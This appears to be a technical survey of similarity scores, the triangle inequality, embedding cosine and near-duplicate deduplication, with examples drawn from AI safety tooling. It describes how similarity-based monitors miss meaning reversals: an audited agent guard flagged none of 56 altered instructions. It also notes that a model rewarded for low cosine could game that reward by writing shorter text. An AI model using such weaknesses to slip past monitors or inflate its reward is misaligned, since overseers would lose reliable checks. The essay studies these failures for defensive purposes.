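Ratings alone can't easily refute the triangle inequality. Suppose someone rates the dissimilarity of the three pairs among three items as 1, 1 and 5. These numbers break the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. The order of the pairs and the gaps between them stay the same, and a rating scale has no fixed zero that would rule out the change.

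Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, avoided this problem by also assuming segmental additivity. Under this assumption, if y lies on the line between x and z, the distances from x to y and from y to z add up to the distance from x to z. Adding a constant to every distance would break this equality, because the sum of the two shorter distances would grow by twice the constant and the longer distance by the constant only once. The experiments used items that varied in two distinct ways, including house plants, parallelograms and schematic faces. Items that differed in both ways seemed farther apart than the triangle inequality and segmental additivity together allow. This held for similarity ratings, classifications and recognition errors.

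The result shows that the two assumptions can't both hold for such items, but not which one fails. *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) keeps the triangle inequality and gives up additivity. Its model uses psychologist Roger Shepard's law that similarity falls exponentially as distance grows. The model gives a true distance that has a maximum value, and distances along a line don't add up.

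Shepard's law also makes a direct test possible, as Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017) showed in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*. If similarity equals e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance, then adding distances corresponds to multiplying similarities. The triangle inequality becomes

sim(A, C) ≥ sim(A, B) · sim(B, C)

The researchers recruited 431 people online to rate the similarity of pairs from 1 to 9, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If two pairs are each rated 7, they become 0.75 each, with a product of 0.56. A rating of 5 for the third pair becomes 0.5, which is below the product and so breaks the rule. The researchers chose 19 triplets of countries and 21 of other things, such as razor, knife and fork, in which they expected two pairs to seem similar and the third not. Random ratings would break the rule 25% of the time. The share of people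 who broke it was significantly higher than 25% for 4 of the country triplets and 10 of the others, including 41% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia and 59% for razor, knife and fork.

When Yearsley and colleagues left out ratings that made a violation impossible, the counts changed to 3 of 19 and 14 of 21, and the result for countries was no longer distinguishable from chance. Since they picked triplets likely to cause violations, the experiment shows that violations occur but not how common they are. The finding also depends on Shepard's law. If similarity instead falls as e raised to minus the square of the distance, two similarities of 0.75 require the third to be only 0.32 or higher, and a rating of 5 is not a violation. Yearsley and colleagues argue that the squared form suits only items that people easily confuse, but the choice of form affects which ratings count as violations, just as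 the choice between cosine distance and the angle does.

### Geometric models that allow for context

Defenders of geometric models reply that people change what they attend to between comparisons. Yearsley and colleagues describe several models that allow for this. In Krumhansl's model, people may compare two objects only along the dimensions they share, so Cuba is close to Jamaica in geography and close to Russia in politics. Nosofsky's model gives each dimension an attention weight that can vary. Distances in such a space violate the triangle inequality only when the weights change between comparisons.

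Yearsley and colleagues object that these models don't predict when the weights will change. A researcher who can choose the weights after seeing the ratings can fit almost any result. Their preferred model uses mathematics from quantum theory and predicts the violation for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia from a few assumptions about the countries. But they can't yet work out from ratings how many dimensions each concept should have.

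An experiment with faces suggests a middle position, in which violations can come from a few ambiguous items instead of being spread evenly. Laub, Macke and colleagues, in *Inducing Metric Violations in Human Similarity Judgements*, asked people to rate the similarity of every pair among 20 faces four times. For each of three people, they found a group of clearly male and clearly female faces whose ratings fitted straight-line distances almost perfectly. Adding one face that earlier viewers had called male about half the time made the fit worse, and for the person they describe in most detail it also broke the triangle inequality in several places. The researchers had selected the clearly male and female faces for their good fit, so the experiment can't show how often people's judgements fit distances this well. Ambiguous items are common in safety work. For example, a prompt about poisons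 may resemble both a pharmacology question and a request for help with a murder.

### Recognition systems that break the axioms

Engineers care more about reducing errors than about matching human judgement. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues, 2013) argues that enforcing the metric axioms often makes image recognition less accurate. The paper compares 20 published results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test of whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. It counts a method as metric only if the method's final score satisfies every axiom. The best metric method was right 85.65% of the time, compared with 93.30% for the best non-metric method.

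Scheirer and colleagues found a similar gap on Caltech 101, where a program sorts photographs of objects into categories. With 30 training images per category, the best non-metric method scored 84.30% and the best metric one 72.60%. With 15 images, the gap was only one percentage point, 74.70% against 73.70%. They think good systems gain accuracy by adapting each comparison to its context, for instance by using different classifiers for different head positions. A score that adapts this way can depend on which image comes first. Many of the systems also compare an image with a model of a whole category, and the metric axioms don't apply to comparisons between different kinds of thing.

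However, the methods differed in many ways besides whether they obeyed the axioms. The three most accurate face results came from systems that used outside data during recognition, and the best non-metric score excluding those three was 88.13%. The metric face results were all from 2008 to 2010, while some of the non-metric results were from 2011 and 2012. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases they couldn't tell whether enforcing the axioms had helped or hurt, and they recommend using true distances as components of larger systems.

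Their label "non-metric" also covers methods that could use a true distance instead. One of them matches two processed images when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and a threshold on the angle between them would accept the same pairs.

Scheirer and colleagues also looked for violations in three leading face recognition systems and found some in each. Violations were rare in the system that scored highest in the face comparison, so a system doesn't need frequent violations to be accurate. For this test, the researchers converted each score to a distance by subtracting it from the largest score. Subtracting from a larger number would have removed violations of the triangle inequality without changing any decision, just as adding 3 did for the three ratings.

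### When the target is not a distance

The harm from forcing a score into the wrong space is clearer when the correct answers themselves break the triangle inequality. *Towards Robust Trajectory Embedding for Similarity Computation* (Si, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies this with the routes of taxis and other vehicles. A standard way to compare routes is dynamic time warping, which finds the in-order pairing of their points with the smallest total distance, allowing one point to match several. In the paper's example, route A is 4 from route B and B is 9 from route C, but A is 15 from C, more than the sum of 13.

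Dynamic time warping is slow, so engineers train models to embed routes so that the straight-line distances between them approximate its scores. But no embedding can match scores of 4 between A and B, 9 between B and C, and 15 between A and C. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the first two distances are correct, the third is at most 13. The errors on the three pairs must therefore add up to at least 2. In six collections of real routes, between 15% and 38% of triplets violated the triangle inequality under dynamic time warping.

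Si and colleagues added a second distance that can break the triangle inequality, and had the model learn how to mix it with the straight-line distance for each pair. In one test on routes from Chengdu, the share of the five truly closest routes that the search ranked in its top five rose from 53.54% to 68.33%. Gains elsewhere were often smaller. For one model and measure on routes from Porto, the share rose from 7.42% to 7.46%.

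The gains can't all come from dropping the triangle inequality, because accuracy also rose from 42.50% to 46.72% when the target was the discrete Fréchet distance, which satisfies it. One possible reason is that straight-line space imposes stricter limits than the inequality does. For example, three towns might each be 1 kilometre by rail from a central station and 2 kilometres from each other through it. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but points in straight-line space can't reproduce them, because the station would have to be halfway between every pair of towns. The study is therefore better evidence against forcing every score into straight-line space than against true distances in general.

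### What an index needs from a score

Some tasks, such as searching for leaked test questions, need a score that depends on direction. Exploration can need one too, because an agent may be able to drop off a ledge in one step but take many to climb back. A symmetric distance would misrepresent at least one direction.

A symmetric similarity score can be converted into a true distance without losing accuracy. If the score lies between 0 and 1, we can set the distance to 0 for identical items and to 2 minus the similarity for every other pair. Distances between different items then lie between 1 and 2, so any two of them add up to at least 2 and the triangle inequality always holds. This works even for the overlap coefficient, because the program checks directly whether items are identical instead of relying on the score. The order of the pairs doesn't change, so a search that compares the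 query with every item returns the same neighbours.

This distance is useless to an index, however, because it varies too little to rule anything out. The best lower limit the index could calculate for the other members of a group is 2 − 1, or 1, and every item that differs from the query is already at least that far away, so the index could never skip a group. Tversky similarly called the metric axioms very weak by themselves, since they hold even if every pair of different objects is at distance 1.

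Even scores that closely match human judgement can produce groups that people would reject. Suppose a program's scores agree perfectly with people who find Cuba similar to both Jamaica and Russia but say Jamaica and Russia have nothing in common. If the program groups items by following links between similar pairs, it will still put Jamaica and Russia in the same group.

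## The case that the fault lies in what the score measures

Suppose a program measures the distance between two texts as the difference between their word counts. This distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it is useless for finding leaked test questions, because thousands of unrelated texts have the same length. The metric axioms govern how distances relate to one another but don't determine which differences between texts matter.

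On the third view, AI safety tools fail because their similarity scores measure the wrong thing. A decontamination program has to determine whether two problems have the same solution, a monitor whether two prompts pose the same danger, and a diversity reward whether two attacks use the same tactic, but the available scores respond mainly to wording and topic. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tests the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" reverses the meaning but alters only one of the nine three-word runs. The two versions share eight of ten distinct runs, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.8, a typical threshold for near-duplicates. Jaccard distance already satisfies the axioms of a true distance, so enforcing those axioms can't separate these instructions.

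### Rescaling the axes without changing the model

Another problem with embeddings is that training may leave the angles between them undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) demonstrated this for a simple kind of recommender system, which assigns an embedding to each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts how well a user and an item match from the inner product of their embeddings.

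Let X be a table of past choices, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Training looks for two matrices, A and B, that make XABᵀ close to X. The rows of B are the item embeddings and the rows of XA are the user embeddings. To avoid fitting noise, training also penalises large numbers. One common version minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms depend on A and B only through their product, ABᵀ.

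Now multiply any column of A by 2 and divide the matching column of B by 2. The changes cancel in the product, so the predictions and the penalty stay the same. This works for any nonzero factor and for every column separately. If D is a diagonal matrix of such factors, then

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ

The training objective therefore doesn't determine the scaling, but the scaling affects the cosine between two items. For example, the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Doubling the first axis gives (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 4 − 1 = 3 and each has length √5, so their cosine is now 0.6. Halving the first number in every user embedding keeps the predictions unchanged. A user at (3, 1) had inner products of 4 and 2 with the original items, and the rescaled user at (1.5, 1) has the same inner products with the rescaled items. Halving the items' first axis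 instead would give a cosine of −0.6.

Rescaling can also change which item is nearest. A third item at (0, 1) stays where it is when the first axis doubles. Before the doubling, (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with this item and 0 with (1, −1). Afterwards, the cosines are 0.45 and 0.6, so the nearest neighbour of the item that started at (1, 1) has changed, although the system still recommends the same things. Using angles instead of cosines doesn't help. Angular distance is a true distance both before and after the rescaling, but the angle between the first two items still falls from 90 degrees to 53.

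Steck and colleagues found that in the extreme case where the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permissible scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. Three scalings of the same trained model produced very different patterns of similarity.

The argument depends on the penalty. Another common penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), applies to the user and item embeddings separately, which removes the freedom to rescale and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best guide to similarity. They expect similar or worse problems in deep neural networks but prove nothing about them. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point from stretching axes to any reversible linear change, which preserves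 the information in the embeddings but can alter their cosines. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the same freedom in models that score outputs by multiplying two sets of embeddings.

### What unit-length training settles

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames training on inner products and then comparing by cosine. If training keeps every item embedding at length 1, rescaling an axis normally changes that length. For example, (0.71, 0.71) has a length of about 1, but doubling its first number increases the length to about 1.6.

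Bouhsine's proof that no rescaling can satisfy this rule overlooks some special cases. Suppose the only items are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first axis by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 leaves both at length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Adding an item at (1, 0) rules out this rescaling, which would change the new item's length. A real collection contains thousands of varied items, which will almost always rule out any such rescaling, so the proof's conclusion holds in practice.

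The response concedes that the warning applies to recommender systems trained on inner products, to deep networks whose training affects the scale of each axis in opaque ways, and to embeddings scaled to length 1 only after training. In the last case, the arbitrary scaling has already affected the directions, so an engineer can't tell whether cosines are safe just by checking the lengths. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) notes that OpenAI's and Google's embedding models returned embeddings of length 1 as of April 2025, but that alone doesn't show how the companies trained the models.

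Steck and colleagues' argument is thus a good reason to be cautious about embeddings from a model trained for another purpose, including the hidden states that some monitors compare. It is a weak argument against sentence-embedding models trained with cosine similarity. But Bouhsine goes too far in concluding that such models' scores "reflect genuine semantic relationships". Training with unit-length embeddings makes the cosine well defined, but does not ensure that it tracks the property a tool needs.

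### Embeddings crowded into a few directions

Embeddings are anisotropic when they crowd into a narrow range of directions. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite values on the second axis, but their cosine is 0.98 because the first axis dominates. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one of the 768 coordinates accounts for 41% of the variance, and the average cosine between two random sentences is 0.996. Parupudi (2026) reports these GPT-2 figures in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, which compares 19 similarity measures on embeddings from 19 models.

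Parupudi tested the measures on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for similarity, paraphrase or logical inference. Each measure's score was its rank correlation with the labels, which is 1 when the measure and the labels put the pairs in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. A model counted as crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. On the ten well-spread models, cosine averaged 0.602 and the best alternative added only 0.001. On the nine crowded models, cosine averaged 0.324 and the best alternative added 0.055.

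The table shows how eight of the alternatives did on the crowded models, and whether each is a true distance.

| Measure | True distance? | Average gain over cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two lists | No | +0.053 |
| Canberra distance | Yes | +0.051 |
| Bray–Curtis | No | +0.039 |
| Manhattan distance | Yes | +0.028 |
| Angular distance | Yes, for directions | 0.000 |
| Straight-line distance | Yes | −0.006 |
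| Chebyshev distance | Yes | −0.115 |
| Raw inner product | No | −0.152 |

Manhattan distance adds up the differences between matching coordinates. Canberra distance first divides each difference by the combined size of the two coordinates, while Bray–Curtis divides the whole sum by the combined size of the two lists. On lists of zeros and ones, Bray–Curtis is the same as Dice distance, so it also breaks the triangle inequality. Chebyshev distance is the largest single difference.

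True distances appear near both the top and bottom of the table. How much one huge coordinate can influence the result matters more than whether the score is a true distance. Rank correlation treats that coordinate only as the highest-ranked one, but it can determine the Chebyshev distance by itself.

Parupudi tested this explanation by removing the ten directions with the most variance. On the crowded models, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread models, removing the top ten made cosine slightly worse. The test isn't conclusive, because the top directions may also have contained other information.

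Most of the models trained to produce sentence embeddings had well-spread vectors, so anisotropy is mainly a risk for tools that compare the internal states of ordinary language models. E5-Mistral is one of the exceptions. Its vectors are crowded together even though its developers trained it with cosine similarity.

### Negation, changed numbers and text length

Even a model with well-spread embeddings can place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight gave its negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth scored the two equally. Across a larger set of close paraphrases, eight general-purpose models scored the paraphrase higher than the negation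 about 77% of the time on average.

Cao improved the results by rescaling the axes to give more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases. With 200 training examples, this raised average accuracy on a harder, three-option test from 59% to 74%. The embeddings already contained information about negation, but ordinary cosine gave it too little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result in models that embed both images and text. Adding "not" shifts a text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the embedding's length, but the similarity score reflects this shift poorly.

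The errors are worse when the wrong answer copies the original's wording. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) paired each of 8,327 passages with a faithful rewrite and a near-copy containing one false fact (such as beryllium in place of magnesium) or faulty inference. A small embedding model gave the false copy a higher cosine than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals, which explains part of the gap in cosine. The gap was almost twice as large for the quarter of rewrites that had grown most as for the quarter that had grown least. After retraining, the model scored the faithful rewrite higher in 29% of cases.

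Studies disagree about how hard negation is for embedding models. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that negation often caused errors, while replacing a word with a broader term, such as "penguin" with "bird", caused the fewest. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) found negation the easiest of four kinds of edit. It tested whether models scored a sentence in another language as closer to its correct English translation than to an altered version. Models made more errors with broader terms, antonyms and swaps of who did what to whom. In one collection, accuracy was also about 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

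The two English sentences in that test have almost the same wording, so overlap with the original can't favour the wrong one, whereas in Adeola's test it strongly favours the false copy. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two strongest embedding models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. These models can detect reversals, but a large difference in wording can outweigh the difference in meaning.

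Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with one answer giving a 20% stake and the other 5%. The models chose the correct answer 54% of the time on average, barely better than guessing, and did no better than chance with four-digit whole numbers. A monitor that relies on such embeddings could easily fail to distinguish a safe dose from a lethal one.

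Text length can change the score even when the subjects and writers stay the same. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) truncated 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and, separately, to their first 150. With one model, the average cosine between comments was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. With a second model, BGE, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while a third, mpnet, showed no clear trend. An attacking model rewarded for low cosine under BGE might therefore increase its reward just by writing shorter text.

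An earlier study by Liu suggested that comments by conservative users became more alike after late 2022, while those by liberal users changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained. Length may not be the underlying cause, however, because *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that embeddings crowd together much more when longer texts mix unrelated sentences than when they repeat the same one.

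Training a model to notice small changes in meaning can make it worse at finding relevant documents. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four models with extra examples of negation, swapped roles and changed spatial relations. Search quality fell by 8% to 9% for three models and by 40% for the fourth. Each model had the same training time with and without the extra examples, so some of the loss may come from spending less time on ordinary examples. The researchers recommend using cosine similarity to find candidates and a separate model to check whether they mean the same thing.

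### Replacing the score with a true distance

To test whether a failure comes from what the score measures or from the distance axioms it breaks, an engineer can replace the score with a true distance that ranks all pairs in the same order, convert any threshold to match, and run the tool again. If the tool still fails, the broken axioms didn't cause the failure. If the failure disappears, the tool was relying on more than the order of the scores, as a search index does when it uses cosine distances to rule out whole groups.

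Frias audited a guard in a working AI agent system. The guard compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. Their cosines with the originals ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, and the reversed drug instruction scored 0.96. Measured as angles, the alarm threshold is about 53 degrees, and every rewrite is within 34 degrees of its original. The guard would therefore still miss all of them if it used the angle, which is a true distance, instead of the cosine.

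Another system that Frias examined made a similar replacement, and its developers apparently didn't realise that it would have no effect. The system moved unit-length embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved space with its own true distance, and ranked items by that distance. Frias proved that for unit-length embeddings this distance always falls as cosine rises, so it gives the same ranking as cosine.

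A failure that survives the replacement could still come from a bad threshold, so Frias tried other thresholds for the guard and measured its balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of altered rewrites it caught and the share of faithful ones it accepted. Guessing scores 0.5, and no threshold scored above 0.58, even when Frias used the correct answers to choose it. The original threshold was badly placed, since no rewrite came near it, but moving it could not have fixed the guard.

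Switching to a stronger embedding model didn't help either. In ordinary writing, someone can reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase may replace most of the words. In Frias's examples, reversals had an average single-token Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with 0.06 for full paraphrases. A formula that took word overlap into account reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of texts but only 0.53 on a separately written set. These sets were small, one annotator labelled them, and the guard was the only deployed system Frias audited end to end.

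The replacement test has limits. No true distance can reproduce all of containment's rankings, because containment isn't symmetric. The test can also mislead when a tool averages scores or weights votes by them. The third view needs its own test, because after any failure someone can claim that the score measured the wrong thing. Researchers must name in advance the property the score should measure, have people label pairs for it, and compare pairs that overlap equally in wording.

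## Deduplication and chains of near-duplicates

Deduplication is useful for testing the three explanations because its usual score, Jaccard similarity, corresponds to a true distance. If deduplication programs still group dissimilar documents, violations of the distance axioms can't be the whole explanation.

### From n-grams to a single survivor

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, describe a typical program, which they ran on public collections of Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text. It works in six steps:

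1. It turns each document into the set of its five-character n-grams.
2. It ranks all possible n-grams at random 112 times and records each document's lowest-ranked n-gram every time. These 112 values are the document's MinHash signature.
3. It cuts each signature into 14 bands of eight values.
4. It treats two documents as a candidate pair if all eight values match in at least one band.
5. It estimates each candidate pair's Jaccard similarity from the share of the 112 values that match, and links the pair if the estimate is at least 0.8.
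6. It puts documents in the same group whenever a series of links connects them, then keeps one document from each group. Mathematicians call such a group a connected component.

The bands determine which pairs the program compares, as the buckets did in *Nemotron-CC-Math*. By the same formula, a pair with Jaccard similarity S becomes a candidate with probability 1 − (1 − S⁸)¹⁴ under these settings. This is about 92% at a similarity of 0.8, 56% at 0.7 and 5% at 0.5. The estimate in the fifth step is typically off by about 0.04, so the program links some pairs just below the threshold and misses some just above it. The program reduced the Arabic text from 283 million documents to 179 million.

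Other developers change the last steps. Reflection checks candidate pairs by counting the token edits between them, then deletes the document with the lower priority or quality. It accepts some wrong deletions in return for speed. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers keep one document per group, preferring curated and recent ones.

### What duplicates do to a model

The classic evidence that duplicates threaten privacy dates from 2021 and 2022 and comes from models much smaller than today's. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* compares three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on a different version of C4, a large collection of web pages. One version was the original, another had near-duplicate documents removed, and the third had repeated passages of 50 tokens removed. Each model then generated 100,000 texts with no prompt.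 After one pass through the training data, the first model copied 1.926% of its output word for word from that data, in passages of at least 50 tokens. The share was 0.189% for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.138% for the one trained without repeated passages.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the same three models by giving them the start of a training passage and counting the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, removing repeated passages cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2%. But deduplication didn't help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that any method fast enough for so much text misses some copies, and is more likely to do so when a passage has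 hundreds of them.

These percentages are a poor guide to current models, because larger models memorise more. In another experiment, on a sample rich in repeated text, Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the memorised share by 19 percentage points. The 2021 study also counted all copying alike, whether the model repeated a phone number or a common phrase. According to the study, deduplication alone can't protect passwords or medical records, which should never be in training data.

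### How near-duplicates drift apart

Most of the groups that the 2021 study found in C4 were pairs, about 1.8 million of them, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 documents and one had 250,933. A group that large might be an advertisement template with different city names filled in, or it might be a long chain whose ends have little in common. Its size alone isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose a blog's front page shows its nine latest posts, all of the same length and with no wording in common. A web crawler saves the page each time a new post replaces the oldest. Two successive copies share eight of the ten posts they contain between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.8 (ignoring the few n-grams that span two posts), and the program links them. The tenth copy has none of the posts in the first, but the program still puts all ten copies in one group and deletes nine. If it keeps the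 first or last copy, it deletes the other, even though the two have no posts in common.

The triangle inequality limits this drift for only a few links. If each link requires a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, it allows a distance of up to 0.2. The ends of a two-link chain therefore have a similarity of at least 0.6, but after five links the inequality no longer guarantees any overlap. Losing every original n-gram actually takes at least seven links. For example, a document with 64 n-grams can gain 16, 20 and 25 new ones in three steps, then lose 25, 20, 16 and finally 3 of the original ones in four more. Each version has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before.

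Embeddings can drift in the same way. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, two linked embeddings can be up to about 25.8 degrees apart. Three links can add up to 78 degrees, where the similarity is 0.22, and four can reach 103 degrees, where it is −0.23. A stricter threshold only increases the number of links needed for the same drift. At 0.99, each link allows 8.1 degrees, so twelve links can exceed 90 degrees.

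Replacing the score with a true distance that ranks pairs in the same order doesn't change the groups, because the same pairs are linked once the threshold is converted to match. The error comes from the grouping rule, which assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The triangle inequality guarantees only that A is within twice the threshold distance of C. Grouping exact copies is safe because their threshold is zero, and twice zero is still zero.

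### Deduplication with embeddings

SemDeDup, a method from 2023, uses embeddings to look for documents that express the same thing in different words. The version in NVIDIA's data tools computes an embedding for every document and sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters with k-means. It then compares documents within each cluster by cosine similarity. Pairs with a similarity above a set threshold count as duplicates, and the program keeps one document from each set of duplicates.

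Sorting items into clusters first means far fewer comparisons, but two duplicates that fall into different clusters are both kept. NVIDIA's example settings use 100 clusters and a threshold of 0.99. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a similar process for videos, with 10,000 clusters. That process removed about 30% of the training data and kept the highest-resolution version of each duplicated video.

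SemDeDup can produce chains even though it never forms connected components. According to the pseudo-code in *FairDeDup* (2024), it orders the items in each cluster and drops any item whose similarity to an earlier one is above the threshold, even if it has already dropped the earlier item. Suppose B is close to A, and C is close to B but not to A. In the order A, B, C, the program drops B because of A and C because of B, so no item close to C remains. In the order A, C, B, it drops only B.

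*FairDeDup* uses a different rule, designed to keep under-represented groups of people in image collections. The program picks an unprocessed item, finds every item whose similarity to it is above the threshold, and keeps one item from that neighbourhood. Every item in the neighbourhood is within one link of the starting item, so the kept item is at most two links from anything deleted. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, the kept item therefore has a similarity of at least 0.62 to each deleted item.

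### Breaking the chains

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, ran into this problem while grouping more than 8 billion images. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (Gusev and Xu, 2020) illustrates it with a sequence of pictures in which a cat gradually turns into a dog. Each picture is a near-duplicate of the next, but there's no obvious place to divide the sequence.

The system first joins all linked images into groups, then splits those groups. It picks one image at random from a group and compares every other image with it directly. The images that match form a new group with the chosen one, and the process repeats on the rest. This prevents a cat and a dog from being grouped together just because a chain of intermediate images links them. The random choice partly determines where the chain is split.

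Gusev and Xu also used short chains deliberately. When a new image doesn't match the lead image of a group, the system compares it with other images that are very close to the lead. If it matches one of them, the system adds it to the group. This step increased the share of near-duplicates the system found by 13%. They could do this because their classifier, the trained model that decides whether two images match, made very few false matches. Human reviewers found no errors among 6,700 images that the system had identified as copies of one copyrighted picture.

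Developers of text collections have tried other repairs. *FOLD* (2026) describes a program that compares each new document only with those it has already admitted, so a deleted document can never cause another deletion. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a collection of computer code whose developers group all linked files but keep half of each group, rounded up, instead of one file. This method limits the damage when a group contains unlike files, but it also keeps 500 files from a group of 1,000 nearly identical ones.

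The table applies five rules to the blog's ten front pages. Rules that depend on order take the pages in the order the crawler saved them. Only consecutive pages count as close, because pages two apart share just seven of the eleven distinct posts they contain between them, a similarity of 0.64.

| Rule | Pages kept | Is every deleted page close to a kept one? |
|---|---|---|
| Join all linked pages and keep one | 1 | No |
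| Drop any page close to an earlier one, even a dropped one | 1 | No |
| Join all linked pages and keep half | 5 | Not always |
| Split around pages chosen at random and keep those pages | 4 or 5 | Yes |
| Drop only pages close to one already kept | 5 | Yes |

The last two rules work because the program compares each deleted page directly with one that stays, so they would give the same assurance with a score that violates the triangle inequality. This supports the view that good similarity scores needn't be distances, as long as the program doesn't draw conclusions about pairs it never compared.

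Comparing documents directly can also remove false links but leave chains intact. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes deduplicating 12.7 billion documents in 32 parts. After joining linked documents, the program computes the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair in each group with fewer than 500 documents. Larger groups have too many pairs for this, so the program runs MinHash on them again with 200 bands of 31 values. By the banding formula, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 would almost always share at least one band, but a pair at 0.8 would do so only 18% of the time. Both steps remove weak links, but every link in the blog example is genuine, so checking links against a threshold of 0.8 would leave the whole chain in place.

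### When one false link joins two groups

A single incomplete record can create a bad group, even without a long chain of near-duplicates. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that find records of the same real-world thing, such as a restaurant. In its example, Sakura Sushi has one record for its Portland branch and another for its Seattle branch, each with an address and phone number. A third record has only the name. It matches the Portland record with a score of 0.91 and the Seattle record with 0.88, because it contains nothing that contradicts either. The program then puts both branches in one group without comparing them to each other.

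The broken triangle inequality matters here. If one minus the score were a true distance, the two branches would need a score of at least 0.79 with each other. A nearly empty record can match almost anything, much as a short text can have a perfect overlap coefficient with two unrelated documents. A true distance would prevent two links from connecting such dissimilar branches, although longer chains could still join them.

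Pavani and colleagues compared three ways of grouping records. The simplest assigns each record to the group of its best match, so links can't form chains. The second joins all linked records. The third starts from the best-match groups and merges two of them only if every comparison between their representative records, up to three from each group, succeeds. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of joined pairs that belong together with the share of true pairs that the method joined. A perfect score is 1.

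On a set of 5 million records, joining all linked records reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002, because common values chained unrelated records into huge groups. The checked mergers kept F1 at 0.667. But on Cora, a set of 1,879 references to academic papers, joining all linked records raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885, and the checked mergers reached 0.876. Chains can recover many true duplicates that a cautious rule leaves separate.

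The researchers conclude that joining all links is safe when more than 90% of the pairs joined by the simple method are correct, but their own results on a set of place names are an exception. There, 99.4% of those pairs were correct, yet joining all links lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771. The checked mergers raised it to 0.972. Even a very small share of false links can do harm when each one joins two whole groups.

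### When two kinds of link combine

Two relations that each link items into small groups can create a giant group when combined. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, tested this on six collections of instructions and similar texts. They divided each collection into short units, such as the steps of a repair guide. One relation linked units with nearly the same wording, defined as a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85 between their sets of three-word runs. The other linked all units from the same document.

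If two repair guides both include the step "disconnect the battery", the wording relation links those two steps, and the document relation links each step to the rest of its guide. Together, the relations put both guides in one group, and a third guide that shares any other step with either of them joins the group too.

The table shows the share of all units in the largest group.

| Collection | Linked by wording | Linked by document | Linked by either |
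|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.31% | 1.56% | 98.80% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.17% | 0.06% | 41.64% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.79% | 0.26% | 13.76% |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.93% | 0.15% | 10.57% |
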